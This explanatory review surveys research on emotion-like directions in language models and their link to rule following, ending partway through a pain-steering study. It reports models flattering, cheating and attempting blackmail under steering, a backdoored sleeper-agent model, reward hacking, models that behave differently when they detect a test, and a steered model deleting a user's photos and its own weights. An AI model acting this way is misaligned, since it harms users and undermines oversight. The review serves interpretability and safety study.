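# Emotion-like internal representations in language models and their effect on norm following

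## What does it mean for a language model to represent an emotion?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found patterns in these activations that correspond to emotions. One pattern grows stronger when the text involves fear, another when it involves guilt. In April 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported 171 such patterns in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross write in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that strengthening or weakening some of these patterns changed how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or attempted blackmail in a simulated company. Findings like these raise the question of whether emotion-like patterns help a model follow its rules.

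Many psychologists think emotions help people follow rules. People who break a rule they accept tend to feel bad, and they act to repair the damage or to avoid the feeling next time. According to *Do Moral Emotions Interact with Self-Control and Unstructured Socializing*, guilt often leads to confession and apology and deters rule-breaking. People can anticipate guilt while deciding what to do. Shame deters less reliably because it is also associated with blaming others. Fear also deters people from breaking rules that carry a punishment. *Attentional Orientation Patterns toward Emotional Faces* links low fear and a weak response to signs of punishment with serious conduct problems. *Childhood Disorder* reports clear deficits in guilt among 39% of children with oppositional or conduct disorders, compared with 5% of children without a diagnosis.

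These are correlations, and guilt and fear are probably only part of the explanation. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) gave online participants a sum of money that shrank every second until they had moved a circle across a screen, and told them that the rule was to wait at a red light. Participants acted alone and anonymously, faced no penalty for breaking the rule, and lost at least half their money by waiting. Between 55% and 70% of them still waited. Gächter and colleagues attribute most of this to plain respect for rules and to beliefs about what other people do and approve of, although people prone to shame followed the rule more often. *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms* tested the narrower theory that people comply because they dislike disappointing others, and found evidence against it. A model could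 therefore follow rules without anything like guilt, so good conduct alone is no evidence that it has anything like guilt.

Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to reduce its prediction errors. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The penalty is a number that changes the weights so that similar outputs become less likely. Nothing in this procedure requires an unpleasant state such as guilt, and the model need not receive any penalties once training is over.

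A mechanism that enforces norms would therefore have to be something the network learned and retained. Pretraining is an obvious source, because human writing is full of people who do wrong, feel guilty and confess, and a network that represents guilt can predict such passages better. Post-training might link that representation to the model's own conduct, or it might equally make forbidden outputs improbable without involving the representation. To work as guilt is supposed to work in people, the representation would have to become active when the model breaks a rule or is about to, and its activity would have to make the violation less likely or repair more likely.

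In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) doubts that text can supply the stakes that make human emotions matter to the people who have them. A model can ignore a description of a low battery, or a later sentence can contradict it, whereas a robot with a flat battery stops. This argument concerns whether a model has emotions of its own. It leaves open whether a learned pattern can influence the model's conduct, which requires experiments to determine.

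### Activations, directions and steering

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "regretful" might become "regret" and "ful". For each token the model keeps a vector, an ordered list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step in essence as

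new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information already at a token's position. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. In the sentence "I broke the vase and hid it", the vector for "it" might at first encode little more than the word itself. Later layers might add that "it" refers to the vase and that the speaker is concealing damage.

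Such a vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An emotion direction is a direction in that space along which activations differ when the text involves the emotion. Researchers usually find one by subtracting the average activation on other text from the average on emotional text. This treats a concept as a single straight direction, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also list concepts for which it fails.

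Researchers can use a direction as a probe, measuring how far an activation lies along it, or steer with it, adding or subtracting it while the model runs. Suppose a residual stream held only two numbers, (6, 8), and the fear direction was (0.8, −0.6), a vector of length 1. The probe multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds the results, giving 6 × 0.8 + 8 × (−0.6) = 0, so the activation has no fear component. Steering strength is a fraction of the activation's length, which is 10 here, so a strength of 0.1 means adding a vector of length 1. This gives (6.8, 7.4) and a probe value of 1. Subtracting the same vector from the original activation gives a probe value of −1. The model continues from the altered numbers, and the researcher compares its output with what it produces without steering.

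Researchers have to choose an emotion before they can find a direction of this kind, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without that choice. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers then guess a label for each direction, or SAE feature, from the passages that activate it most. For example, they might label a feature "remorse" if it responds to "I'm so sorry, this was my fault". The rebuilding is also imperfect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with 16,384 directions for Google's model Gemma 2 9B, and the rebuilt activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

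Psychologists often place emotions on two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Joy and grief are far apart in valence, while anger and excitement are both high in arousal. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found directions that approximate these scales in three openly available models. Positions along these directions correlated with human ratings of 44,728 English words at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, which depends more on context that a single word cannot provide. The two scales also miss some distinctions between emotions. Zare points out that shame concerns the self while guilt concerns an act, and that embarrassment, unlike guilt, needs an audience. An experiment that changes only valence and arousal therefore cannot isolate guilt.

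### Four claims that need different evidence

"The model represents guilt" can mean at least four things: that an internal pattern tracks guilt in text, that the pattern predicts what the model will do, that changing the pattern changes what the model does, or that the model feels guilty. People often conflate these meanings.

Tracking is the easiest to establish, but high accuracy is not enough, because a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the emotion, such as the word "sorry" or the style of confessional writing. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such correlations. A fair test uses new kinds of text, including stories that describe a guilty situation without naming the feeling, and calm text that contains emotional words. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, which compares the probe's accuracy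 with that of the same kind of probe trained on randomly assigned labels.

Predicting misbehaviour from a model's internal state requires measuring that state before the model acts. The survey by Barez and colleagues gives an example that doesn't involve emotion. Researchers trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024, and then misbehaves. A simple probe, built from pairs such as a yes and a no answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?", separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, scoring above 99% where chance is 50%. The probe can therefore warn of misbehaviour, but its accuracy does not show that the pattern it measures produces the misbehaviour. With emotions, a hopeless task might both activate a desperation direction and make cheating more likely, without either causing the other. Comparing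 repeated runs of the same task, some of which end in cheating, is therefore more informative than comparing hard tasks with easy ones.

Only intervention can show that a pattern affects behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma 2 to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and decomposed a truth probe into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Removing features that had weight in the probe and to which the model's output was also sensitive reversed up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe reversed about 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Much of what a successful probe detects may therefore have little to do with the model's behaviour. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the effective features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of the facts, so it made the model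 more likely to answer "False" but not more honest. An emotion direction could similarly shift a model's general preference for certain answers, and an observer could mistake that shift for conscience.

Steering experiments therefore need controls, such as steering along random directions and checking that the output still makes sense. Sun and colleagues used nine random directions in their tests of refusal and flattery and found no systematic effect. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blinded raters agreed unanimously that steering between joy and anger changed the tone of the text as intended. The text stayed fluent when steered toward joy but became garbled profanity when steered toward anger. A model in that condition will fail to complete a harmful request for reasons unrelated to any norm. Results that pass both checks are still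 limited, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, an added vector can disturb several features at once or work through pathways the model does not ordinarily use. Removing a pattern without effect also does not prove that the model makes no use of it, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Whether a model feels anything is a separate question that needs a different kind of evidence. In Zare's account, that evidence is first-person reports or signs that some theory of consciousness treats as indicators. Reports are hard to interpret when the system was trained on human descriptions of feelings. The other three claims do not depend on the answer, because a probe value, a prediction and a change in the rate of cheating would be the same whether or not the model experienced anything. Researchers use the term "functional emotion" for a representation that shapes behaviour roughly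 as an emotion would in a person, without claiming that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross agree that emotion does not require conscious feeling, but they dispute whether the patterns in Claude do enough to be called emotions.

### How researchers measure norm following

Norm following here means that a model keeps to rules it has been taught or given, and the evidence for it is the model's behaviour. Researchers repeatedly use six kinds of behaviour to measure it, all of them imperfect.

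- Refusing harmful requests. Researchers send the model a standard set, such as the benchmark HarmBench, and usually have a second model classify the replies. The classifier judges only text. Words like "sorry" and "can't" are typical of refusals, so a change in vocabulary can look like a change in policy, and a garbled reply may be hard to classify at all.
- Not refusing harmless requests, for instance a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that answers everything gets a perfect score, so this measure is informative only beside the previous one. If both refusal rates rise together, the model has become more reluctant in general and no better at telling harm from its appearance.
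- Not cheating, or reward hacking: passing a test by a forbidden shortcut. In one common arrangement, which Tiwari and colleagues use for a side experiment, the model writes code that passes the tests it can see and fails hidden ones. Honest mistakes also fail hidden tests, so someone has to inspect the code. A weak model may look honest because it never found the shortcut.
- Not destroying data. The model works in a simulated computer system, and researchers count deletions or overwritten files. A model that does nothing destroys nothing. Permission can be unclear too, since cleaning up old files is sometimes the task.
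- Not flattering, or sycophancy: agreeing with a user because the user holds the view. Agreement is no fault when the user is right, and a model that contradicts everybody would score well. The useful comparison puts the same question with and without the user's opinion.
- Admitting and repairing errors. Apologies are easy to count and cost a model nothing. Steering towards remorse might produce more of them without producing a single restored file, so a serious measure asks whether the model disclosed the specific error and put it right.

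Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report. This affects all six measures, and steering could make the problem worse if the added direction also changed how much a scenario resembled a test to the model.

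## How are emotion representations found, and do they appear in different models?

Researchers need a direction for an emotion such as guilt or desperation before they can test whether it changes any of these measures. Most recent studies obtain one from short stories, following the April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not release that study's code or stories, so other researchers have rebuilt the procedure from its description. The fullest accounts are *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), which applies the procedure to Google's Gemma 2 27B, and *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026), which applies it to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

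### The recipe, step by step

1. A language model writes short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. The prompt forbids the word for the emotion, so the story has to convey it by other means. The Claude study used 171 emotions and 100 topics, with 12 stories for each pairing, or 205,200 stories in all. Every emotion gets the same topics, so differences between topics largely cancel.
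2. The model under study reads the stories, and researchers record its residual stream about two thirds of the way through the layers. They average the vectors from the 50th token of each story onward, because the opening may not yet have established the emotion. They then average over all the stories for that emotion.
3. Researchers subtract the average over all 171 emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, including the fact that they are stories.
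4. They run the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and apply principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They take enough of these directions to cover half the variation in the neutral text, and remove them from the emotion vector.
5. They test the result on text that played no part in the earlier steps.

In symbols, with m(guilt) for the average over guilt stories, m(all) for the average over all emotions, and p₁, p₂ and so on for the neutral directions, each of length 1:

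d = m(guilt) − m(all)

v = d − (d · p₁)p₁ − (d · p₂)p₂ − …

score of a new activation h = (h − m(all)) · v / |v|

In an invented example, the residual stream has only two numbers. Suppose the guilt stories average (4, 2) and all the stories together average (1, 2), a difference of (3, 0). If neutral text varies mainly in the second number, step 4 leaves this difference unchanged, but it would reduce a difference of (3, 1) to (3, 0). Scaled to length 1, the guilt direction is (1, 0). Now suppose the model reads a new text and produces the activation (2.5, 7). Subtracting the overall average gives (1.5, 5), which scores 1.5 along the guilt direction, half the score of an average guilt story. The second number is unusually high, but it doesn't affect the score. Studies differ in the last line of the formula. Hong, for instance, uses cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the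 activation.

Hong's tests on Llama are an example of step 5. Hong used twelve short messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as "My dog passed away" for sadness. For nine of them, the intended emotion scored highest of the twelve candidates. Hong then varied a single number in a message, such as the dose in "I just took [X] mg of Tylenol for my back pain". Fear should rise with the dose and calm should fall. Across six such messages and four emotions, 19 of the 24 scores moved the expected way. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes the same pattern in Claude for doses from 500 to 16,000 milligrams. Because only the number changes, a direction that responded only to fearful words would fail this test.

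Ordinary text gave messier results. Hollowell ran the 171 Gemma directions over 47,274 documents from public collections and looked at the single token on which each direction scored highest. For 90 of them it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. A common one was the digit in "NAME_1", a placeholder for a person's name in anonymised chat logs. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, 66% of the time. The passages around the emotion directions' peaks mostly suited the emotion, though a patent for a combustion engine ranked among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". The directions therefore seem to find emotional passages but not to locate the emotion reliably at a particular token. For research on rule-breaking, a raised score across the whole passage is better evidence than a spike at the token where a model starts to cheat.

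### Labelled sentences and sparse autoencoders

As Hollowell notes, stories may favour stereotyped or explicit displays of emotion, and a direction from Claude's fiction captures emotion only as Claude writes it. An alternative is to use sentences written and labelled by people. The largest English collection of this kind is GoEmotions, which holds 58,009 comments from Reddit. Three or five raters assigned each comment to one or more of 27 emotions or to "neutral".

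*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* tested Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on comments from GoEmotions. Each model picked the emotion of a comment from a list, and the study trained a classifier for each pair of emotions on the activations from correct answers. Gemma chose correctly only about 19% of the time and Mistral about 14%. Requiring at least 100 correct answers per category left 20 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral. The method therefore excludes emotions that a model labels badly, even though the model might represent them well in other settings. It also measures the model only while it classifies comments, and the model's state may be different when it writes or carries out a task. The list of labels can also omit states that matter for safety research.

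A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of emotion words, so it can find a state that nobody thought to look for, but it isn't guaranteed to find any particular one. It might split guilt among several features, such as ones for confessions, apologies and court verdicts, and a researcher who steered with only one of them could wrongly conclude that guilt has no effect. The part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct could also contain something relevant. Averaging over stories, by contrast, always produces a direction for every word on the list, whether or not the model treats that emotion as distinct.

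Small changes to the original method can matter considerably. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, reported that the approach failed to separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions in small models. The directions for opposite emotions should have a negative cosine similarity, but the best result for "happy" and "sad" was +0.32. However, Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text instead of the average over all emotions, which leaves in everything that emotional stories share and so makes all the directions more similar. The study also used ten stories per emotion instead of 1,200. It describes the Claude study as using SAE features, whereas Hollowell and Hong both describe averages over stories. Hong, who followed the original method, found that all five pairs of opposites in Llama 3.1 8B pushed the model's vocabulary in opposing directions.

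A companion paper, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), measured this sensitivity by comparing sets of directions from the same model that differed in eight settings, including layer, token position and number of stories. The correlation between the resulting emotion maps fell almost to zero (0.02 to 0.03), so settings are the first thing to compare when two studies disagree about a model's emotions.

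### From six emotions to 171

Before the Claude study, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust in the activations of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat-13B in *Representation Engineering*. They had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios without words that revealed the emotion. In the later layers, the activations formed a separate cluster for each emotion and further clusters for mixtures such as happiness with sadness. Adding an emotion's direction to the activations changed the tone of the model's replies, and adding the happiness direction also changed its willingness to help with harmful requests.

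Two years later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied how models express emotions rather than how they recognise them. They took 160 everyday situations, gave each a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and told Llama 3.2 3B to reply in each of the same six emotions. To find a direction for each emotion, they subtracted the average of the model's activations across the six versions of each event, leaving only the differences between emotions. When they added these directions to the activations in place of the instruction, the model replied in the intended tone in 91% of test cases. Intervening on selected neurons and attention heads raised this to 99.65%.

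These figures show strong control over style, but they are weaker evidence about emotion. Every prompt had named the emotion ("Always reply in anger"), so the directions may partly encode an instruction about tone. Consistent with this, a classifier could already tell the six emotions apart perfectly at the first layer. The results also varied between models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, steering produced happiness and surprise more than 92% of the time, but the four negative emotions less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes it harder to steer the model toward negative tones.

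The Claude study extended the list from 6 emotions to 171, enough to map them. Hollowell reports that the axis along which the 171 directions varied most accounted for about 27% of the variation. For 45 of the emotions, positions on this axis correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The second axis accounted for about 14% of the variation and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Psychologists have mapped human emotions in a similar way since at least 1980.

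### Replications in open models

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied Apertus-8B, a model with openly available training data, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. The team used only nine stories per emotion, but had each model write a full set and then read both sets. Correlations between the main axis and human valence ratings peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 for Claude.

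The comparison somewhat favors the smaller models, because their figures are the best values among 31 layers for one and 40 for the other, while Claude's figure comes from a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The table gives both best-layer and single-layer figures. Those for Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B are based on the stories that Gemma wrote.

| Model | Source | Highest correlation with valence at any layer | Correlation about two thirds of the way through |
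|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hollowell, citing the original study | – | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Hollowell | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Apertus-8B | van der Ben and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | van der Ben and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.10 |

In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation between valence and the largest axis of variation is high in the early layers, peaks at layer 16 and drops to 0.14 at layer 17. A researcher who applied the original recipe without checking other layers would have concluded that the model has hardly any valence axis. In Apertus, there is almost no correlation in the first half of the network, but it rises steeply after about layer 18. The drop in Gemma probably does not mean that the valence information is lost, because the overall arrangement of the 171 emotions stays much the same from layer to layer and the correlation only measures whether valence is the largest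 axis. But the right layer for a probe or a steering experiment evidently has to be found separately for each model. Van der Ben and colleagues did not steer either model, so their work does not show whether the directions affect behaviour.

Arousal replicated less well. Its correlation with the second axis never exceeded 0.21 in either model with the stories Apertus wrote, but reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma with the stories Gemma wrote. Since both models showed this difference, it seems to come from the stories. Hollowell used the full 205,200 stories and got 0.67 in Gemma 2 27B, almost exactly the figure for Claude, but declined to count this as a replication. The correlation appeared only in the later layers, and it fell to a median of 0.43 when Hollowell redid the analysis with random subsets of 27 emotions.

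Unlike the other replications, Hollowell's used a base model, Gemma 2 27B, which has been through pretraining but no post-training. Its main axis accounted for 26.7% of the variation, against about 27% in Claude, and many of the same families of emotions appeared, including joy, anger and fear. A model can therefore acquire this map from predicting text alone, before developers reward or penalise its conduct.

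#### The steering result that came out backwards

Hong's reproduction on Llama 3.1 8B went furthest, since it included steering. Hong counts 9 of 11 criteria as met. The report's own table marks 10 as passed, but one of those passes only because its criterion ignores whether the effect is positive or negative.

Hong tested Llama's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, which ranged from helpful tasks to unsafe ones. Hong converted the choices into Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players, and measured how strongly each activity activated each emotion direction. For 139 of the 171 emotions, the correlation between activation and rating was above 0.3 or below -0.3. Activities that activated "satisfied" tended to rate highly, while those that activated "disgusted" did not. Llama's results up to this point resembled Claude's.

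Hong then added 35 of the directions, one at a time and at a steering strength of 0.5, while Llama read half of the activities. In Claude, adding directions that went with liked activities tended to raise the activities' ratings, with a correlation of 0.85. In Llama, the correlation was −0.96, and only 3 of the 35 directions moved the ratings the expected way. "Blissful" raised ratings in Claude by 212 points on average, while "content", the nearest equivalent in Hong's set, lowered them in Llama by 4.6. "Hostile" lowered ratings by 303 points in Claude and raised them by 0.7 in Llama.

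Hong suggests that positive steering makes Llama like helpful activities a little more and unsafe ones much less, which lowers the average. An earlier run with fewer kinds of activity supports this, because "grateful" slightly raised the average there. If Hong is right, pleasant emotions in Llama strengthen the model's aversion to unsafe activities, which would bear directly on norm following. But the effects are tiny. Hong attributes this to Llama's narrower range of ratings, but that range is only 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, while the effects are about 50 times smaller. The 35 directions also overlap heavily, since most are either clearly pleasant or clearly unpleasant, so the strong correlation may reflect one small effect of valence measured 35 times. Hong reports no comparison with random directions. The safest conclusion is that similar directions found in the same way may not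 have the same effect in two models.

### Why a human-like map is weak evidence of function

If a model arranges emotions as people do, that is only weak evidence that emotions work in it as they do in people, because we should expect a model that predicts English well to have this arrangement either way. "Scared" and "afraid" fit into nearly the same sentences, while "delighted" and "miserable" seldom do, so a network has to treat the first pair alike and the second pair differently to predict words well. A match with human ratings also doesn't require functional emotions, since a spreadsheet of those ratings would match them perfectly.

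Research that predates language models supports this. In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues found that when people judge the meanings of words in general, the leading dimensions are how good something is and how active it is, which closely resemble valence and arousal. Later studies, which Hollowell also reviews, recovered valence from simple word vectors computed from which words occur near each other.

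Hollowell also measured how much of the emotion geometry exists before the model does any processing. Each token has an embedding, a vector that the model looks up before the first layer and that is the same in every context. Hollowell applied the full procedure to these vectors alone, averaging them in a way that ignores word order. The resulting directions for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at the layer used for the main analysis. The correlation with valence was already 0.48, compared with 0.72 later in the model. A large part of the geometry therefore comes from the vocabulary in the stories.

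Arousal was the exception, rising from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67. So the layers do compute something about emotion from context, and Hong's Tylenol test also supports this. But a model needs such computations just to understand a story, so this evidence strengthens the case for the weakest of the four claims about representing guilt, that the directions track emotion in text.

More direct evidence comes from models that have similar emotion maps but behave differently. Jeong's *Shared Emotion Geometry* compared 21 emotions in small models from six families. Among five of the families, the maps correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B had opposite profiles on a behavioural test of compliance: Qwen gave way more easily on matters of belief but followed procedures inconsistently, and Llama did the reverse. But their maps correlated at 0.81, so the difference in compliance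 does not show up in how the models arrange emotions. It could still lie in how later computation uses the emotion directions, which the maps don't measure.

The map provides a basic check on the method. If "guilty" had appeared next to "playful", there would be little point in steering with it. But the check is too coarse for the question of norms, because dozens of other states are on the unpleasant side of the map with guilt. In Hollowell's analysis of Gemma, guilt and self-reproach formed a family of 14 emotions, separate from low mood. In Claude, a single family of despair and shame covered much of both. Some of these boundaries moved when Hollowell reran the same analysis from a different random starting point. If adding a guilt direction made a model more honest, the effect might come from guilt or from unpleasantness in general. To tell these apart, researchers would need to steer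 the same model with equally unpleasant neighbours such as sadness.

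## Whose emotion is represented: a character's, the user's or the assistant's?

Even a direction that separated guilt from sadness would not show whose guilt it measured. Suppose a fear direction built from fiction becomes active during a conversation. The model may be writing about a sailor in a storm, the user may be waiting for biopsy results, or the user may have told the assistant that its developer will shut it down if it fails the next test. Fear and guilt help keep people to rules because people have a personal stake, and only the last case resembles one. A guilt direction that becomes active when a user confesses to shoplifting may help the model understand the user, but it might not become active when the assistant cheats on a task.

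"The assistant" can mean the language model or the character it writes. A language model can continue any text, and post-training teaches it to write as one consistent character, an AI assistant. Any fear the model attributes to this character could therefore be the same kind of thing as the fear it attributes to the sailor.

### Local states and lasting ones

Zare reports that the Claude study found separate representations for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The present-speaker directions overlapped with directions taken from third-person stories. On this account, much the same direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 would represent fear in a user during the user's message, in the assistant during its reply and in a character in a story, so these directions aren't specific to the model's own emotions.

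These directions represent what Zare calls the "operative" emotion, roughly the one that matters for the text at that point. In this sense the directions are local. If the assistant answers a terrified user calmly, present-speaker fear should be high over the user's words and fall as the reply begins. Human moods usually last longer, often for hours.

However, local readings don't rule out a lasting state. As a model processes text, it stores vectors for each token in the key-value (KV) cache, and attention at every later token can draw on them. If a frightening passage left a trace in the cache, the model could retrieve it hundreds of tokens later, when it became relevant to a decision, even if a fear probe detected nothing in between.

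Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested for such a trace with a general direction for pleasant versus unpleasant states. A model first wrote, without steering, twelve short passages about its "present experience" in two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They then ran the finished text through the model again, adding the direction only at the tokens that belonged to one zone, and switched it off before asking the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The text was the same with and without steering, so only the cache could carry a difference.

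They measured the model's preference as

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and the effect as m with the steered cache minus m with an ordinary one. If the model gave each zone a 50% chance without steering and the steered zone 73% with it, the effect would be about 1. In five of seven open models, hidden steering shifted the choice in the expected direction and in proportion to the dose, while random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed no robust effect.

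The trace did not seem to be about the model in particular. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and when the model predicted the choice of a third person who had never been to either zone. Steering had apparently made the zone seem good or bad for anybody, rather than leaving a record of how the model itself felt there. A hidden state can therefore last and influence decisions without being about the model itself.

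The base version of OLMo-2-32B hardly showed the effect. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse replies. Hollowell found a human-like emotion map in a different base model, so the map may form during pretraining, and later training may connect it to the model's choices.

### The user's distress and the model's own circumstances

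Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports emotion probe readings on questions about the model's own situation. The readings suggest that Mythos represents its circumstances less negatively than earlier Claude models did. However, negative emotions were strongly active in all the models in response to distressed users.

One would expect this if the directions track whichever emotion matters in the conversation. A high reading for distress is therefore poor evidence that the assistant is in distress, since the most likely cause is an unhappy user. An automated monitor that treated such readings as signs of misconduct would probably raise many false alarms in conversations about grief or illness.

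The calmer readings on the model's own situation are harder to interpret. In automated interviews, Mythos rated its feeling about an aspect of its situation as "mildly negative" in 43.2% of cases, and its consistent complaints included abusive users and its lack of input into its own training. Leading questions changed its answers less than they changed the answers of most earlier models. Anthropic says the model's reports tend to correlate well with its behaviour and internal emotion representations. But the reports and the activations could agree because the same training shaped both. A model that has learned to discuss its own shutdown calmly will probably have activations that represent calm as it prepares the answer, whether or not anything is at stake for it. Mythos's answers often included the objection that training had produced its reports and that nobody should trust them.

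### A direction for harm to whoever replies next

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation more specific to the model's own case. They defined pain broadly, to include grief and humiliation, but required the representation to mark the pain as happening now and "to me". They used 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories described pain: bodily injury, loss, social exclusion, being forced to act against one's values, and sustained confusion or failure. The other five were controls that had something in common with pain, such as fear, anger, bad events in the world or painless bodily sensations. Using the usual method with these controls as the baseline, they computed a pain direction for each of 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

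The direction separated pain from control sentences almost perfectly in most models, but this is not very impressive, because word vectors that ignore context also separated pain sentences from everyday statements fairly well. They scored 0.82 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, in a reanalysis in *World Properties without World Models* (2026). The word vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences, which the language models did in every case.

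A test with 420 short conversations is more informative. In some, a user insulted the assistant, repeatedly rejected its work or threatened to shut it down. In others, the user was grieving, injured or in crisis. Tagliabue and colleagues measured the activation just before each model replied, in standard deviations from that model's average over all the conversations. The table gives the means across the 25 models. Its last row comes from a later control in which the user praised, comforted or validated the assistant.

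| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the assistant | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| User's suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.32 |
| Kindness to the assistant | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.36 |

Harm to the assistant scored higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did in all 25 models. Fear, negative emotion and sadness were higher for the suffering user, consistent with the finding for Mythos. Shutdown threats, the closest thing in the set to personal danger, scored +0.70 on fear but only +0.23 on pain, which fits a distinction between a threat and a present injury.

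The conversations differ in more than their target, since the assistant faces hostility while the user faces illness and bereavement. Several controls test whether such differences explain the gap of 1.03 between the first two rows. Four sets of word vectors did not reproduce it, giving gaps from −0.44 to +0.30. The word "you" does not explain it either, because kind remarks addressed to the assistant scored well below hostile ones. In the most closely matched comparison, users aimed the same insults at themselves, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". This removed about half of the pain score's rise above neutral conversations. The target of the insult therefore matters a good deal, but the direction also responds to insulting content regardless of who receives it.

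The way the pain direction was built may also contribute. Its control sentences included fear and anger, so conversations with suffering users, which closely resemble those sentences, should tend to score lower on pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues instead built all the directions against neutral text, the pain direction's cosine similarity with fear rose from 0.12 to 0.58, and with negative emotion from 0.21 to 0.77. The signal that looks specific to the model therefore excludes much of what pain shares with other unpleasant states.

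#### Teapots and Marie Curie

Tagliabue and colleagues tested whether the direction concerns the assistant specifically or whoever speaks next. They first swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered all the lines and the user was about to reply. Harm to the person addressed still scored +0.46, and the other speaker's suffering scored −0.52. They then removed the assistant's label and had the second speaker introduce itself as one of nine characters, including Marie Curie, a talking teapot and a masochist. Harm scored between +0.57 and +0.60 for all nine.

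The typical model kept 77% of the gap between harm and suffering when the roles were swapped, but only 22% when the same lines were presented as dialogue between two characters in a user's book and the model was not a party to the conversation. In the book version, it still kept half or more of the general spread in scores between conversations. The direction seems to track something like "the one who must answer has just come under attack", which is narrower than "someone is suffering" but broader than "I, the assistant, am suffering". It resembles the present-speaker representations that Zare describes in Claude.

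One result hints at something more specific to AI. Harms that only an AI could suffer, such as shutdown, scored about a fifth lower when the model was given a human or object character than when it kept its own name, but no lower when the character was an AI. The drop appeared in only 16 of 25 models, and a model told that it is an object, such as a teapot, may not represent itself as one. Many of the base models' replies in these tests were garbled, and some repeated "I am Maria" in a loop.

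#### What the pain direction does to choices

A personal stake should also affect what a model does. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this mainly in Qwen 2.5 32B, after fine-tuning it to stop answering that an AI has no feelings. They steered it with the pain direction and had it choose between two buttons. One permanently deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other did nothing. The model never chose deletion without steering, but it did 75% of the time when steered with pain, compared with 59% for sadness, 13% for random directions and 3% for fear. The pain-steered model also chose to delete its own weights 75% of the time, and its accuracy on factual questions did not change.

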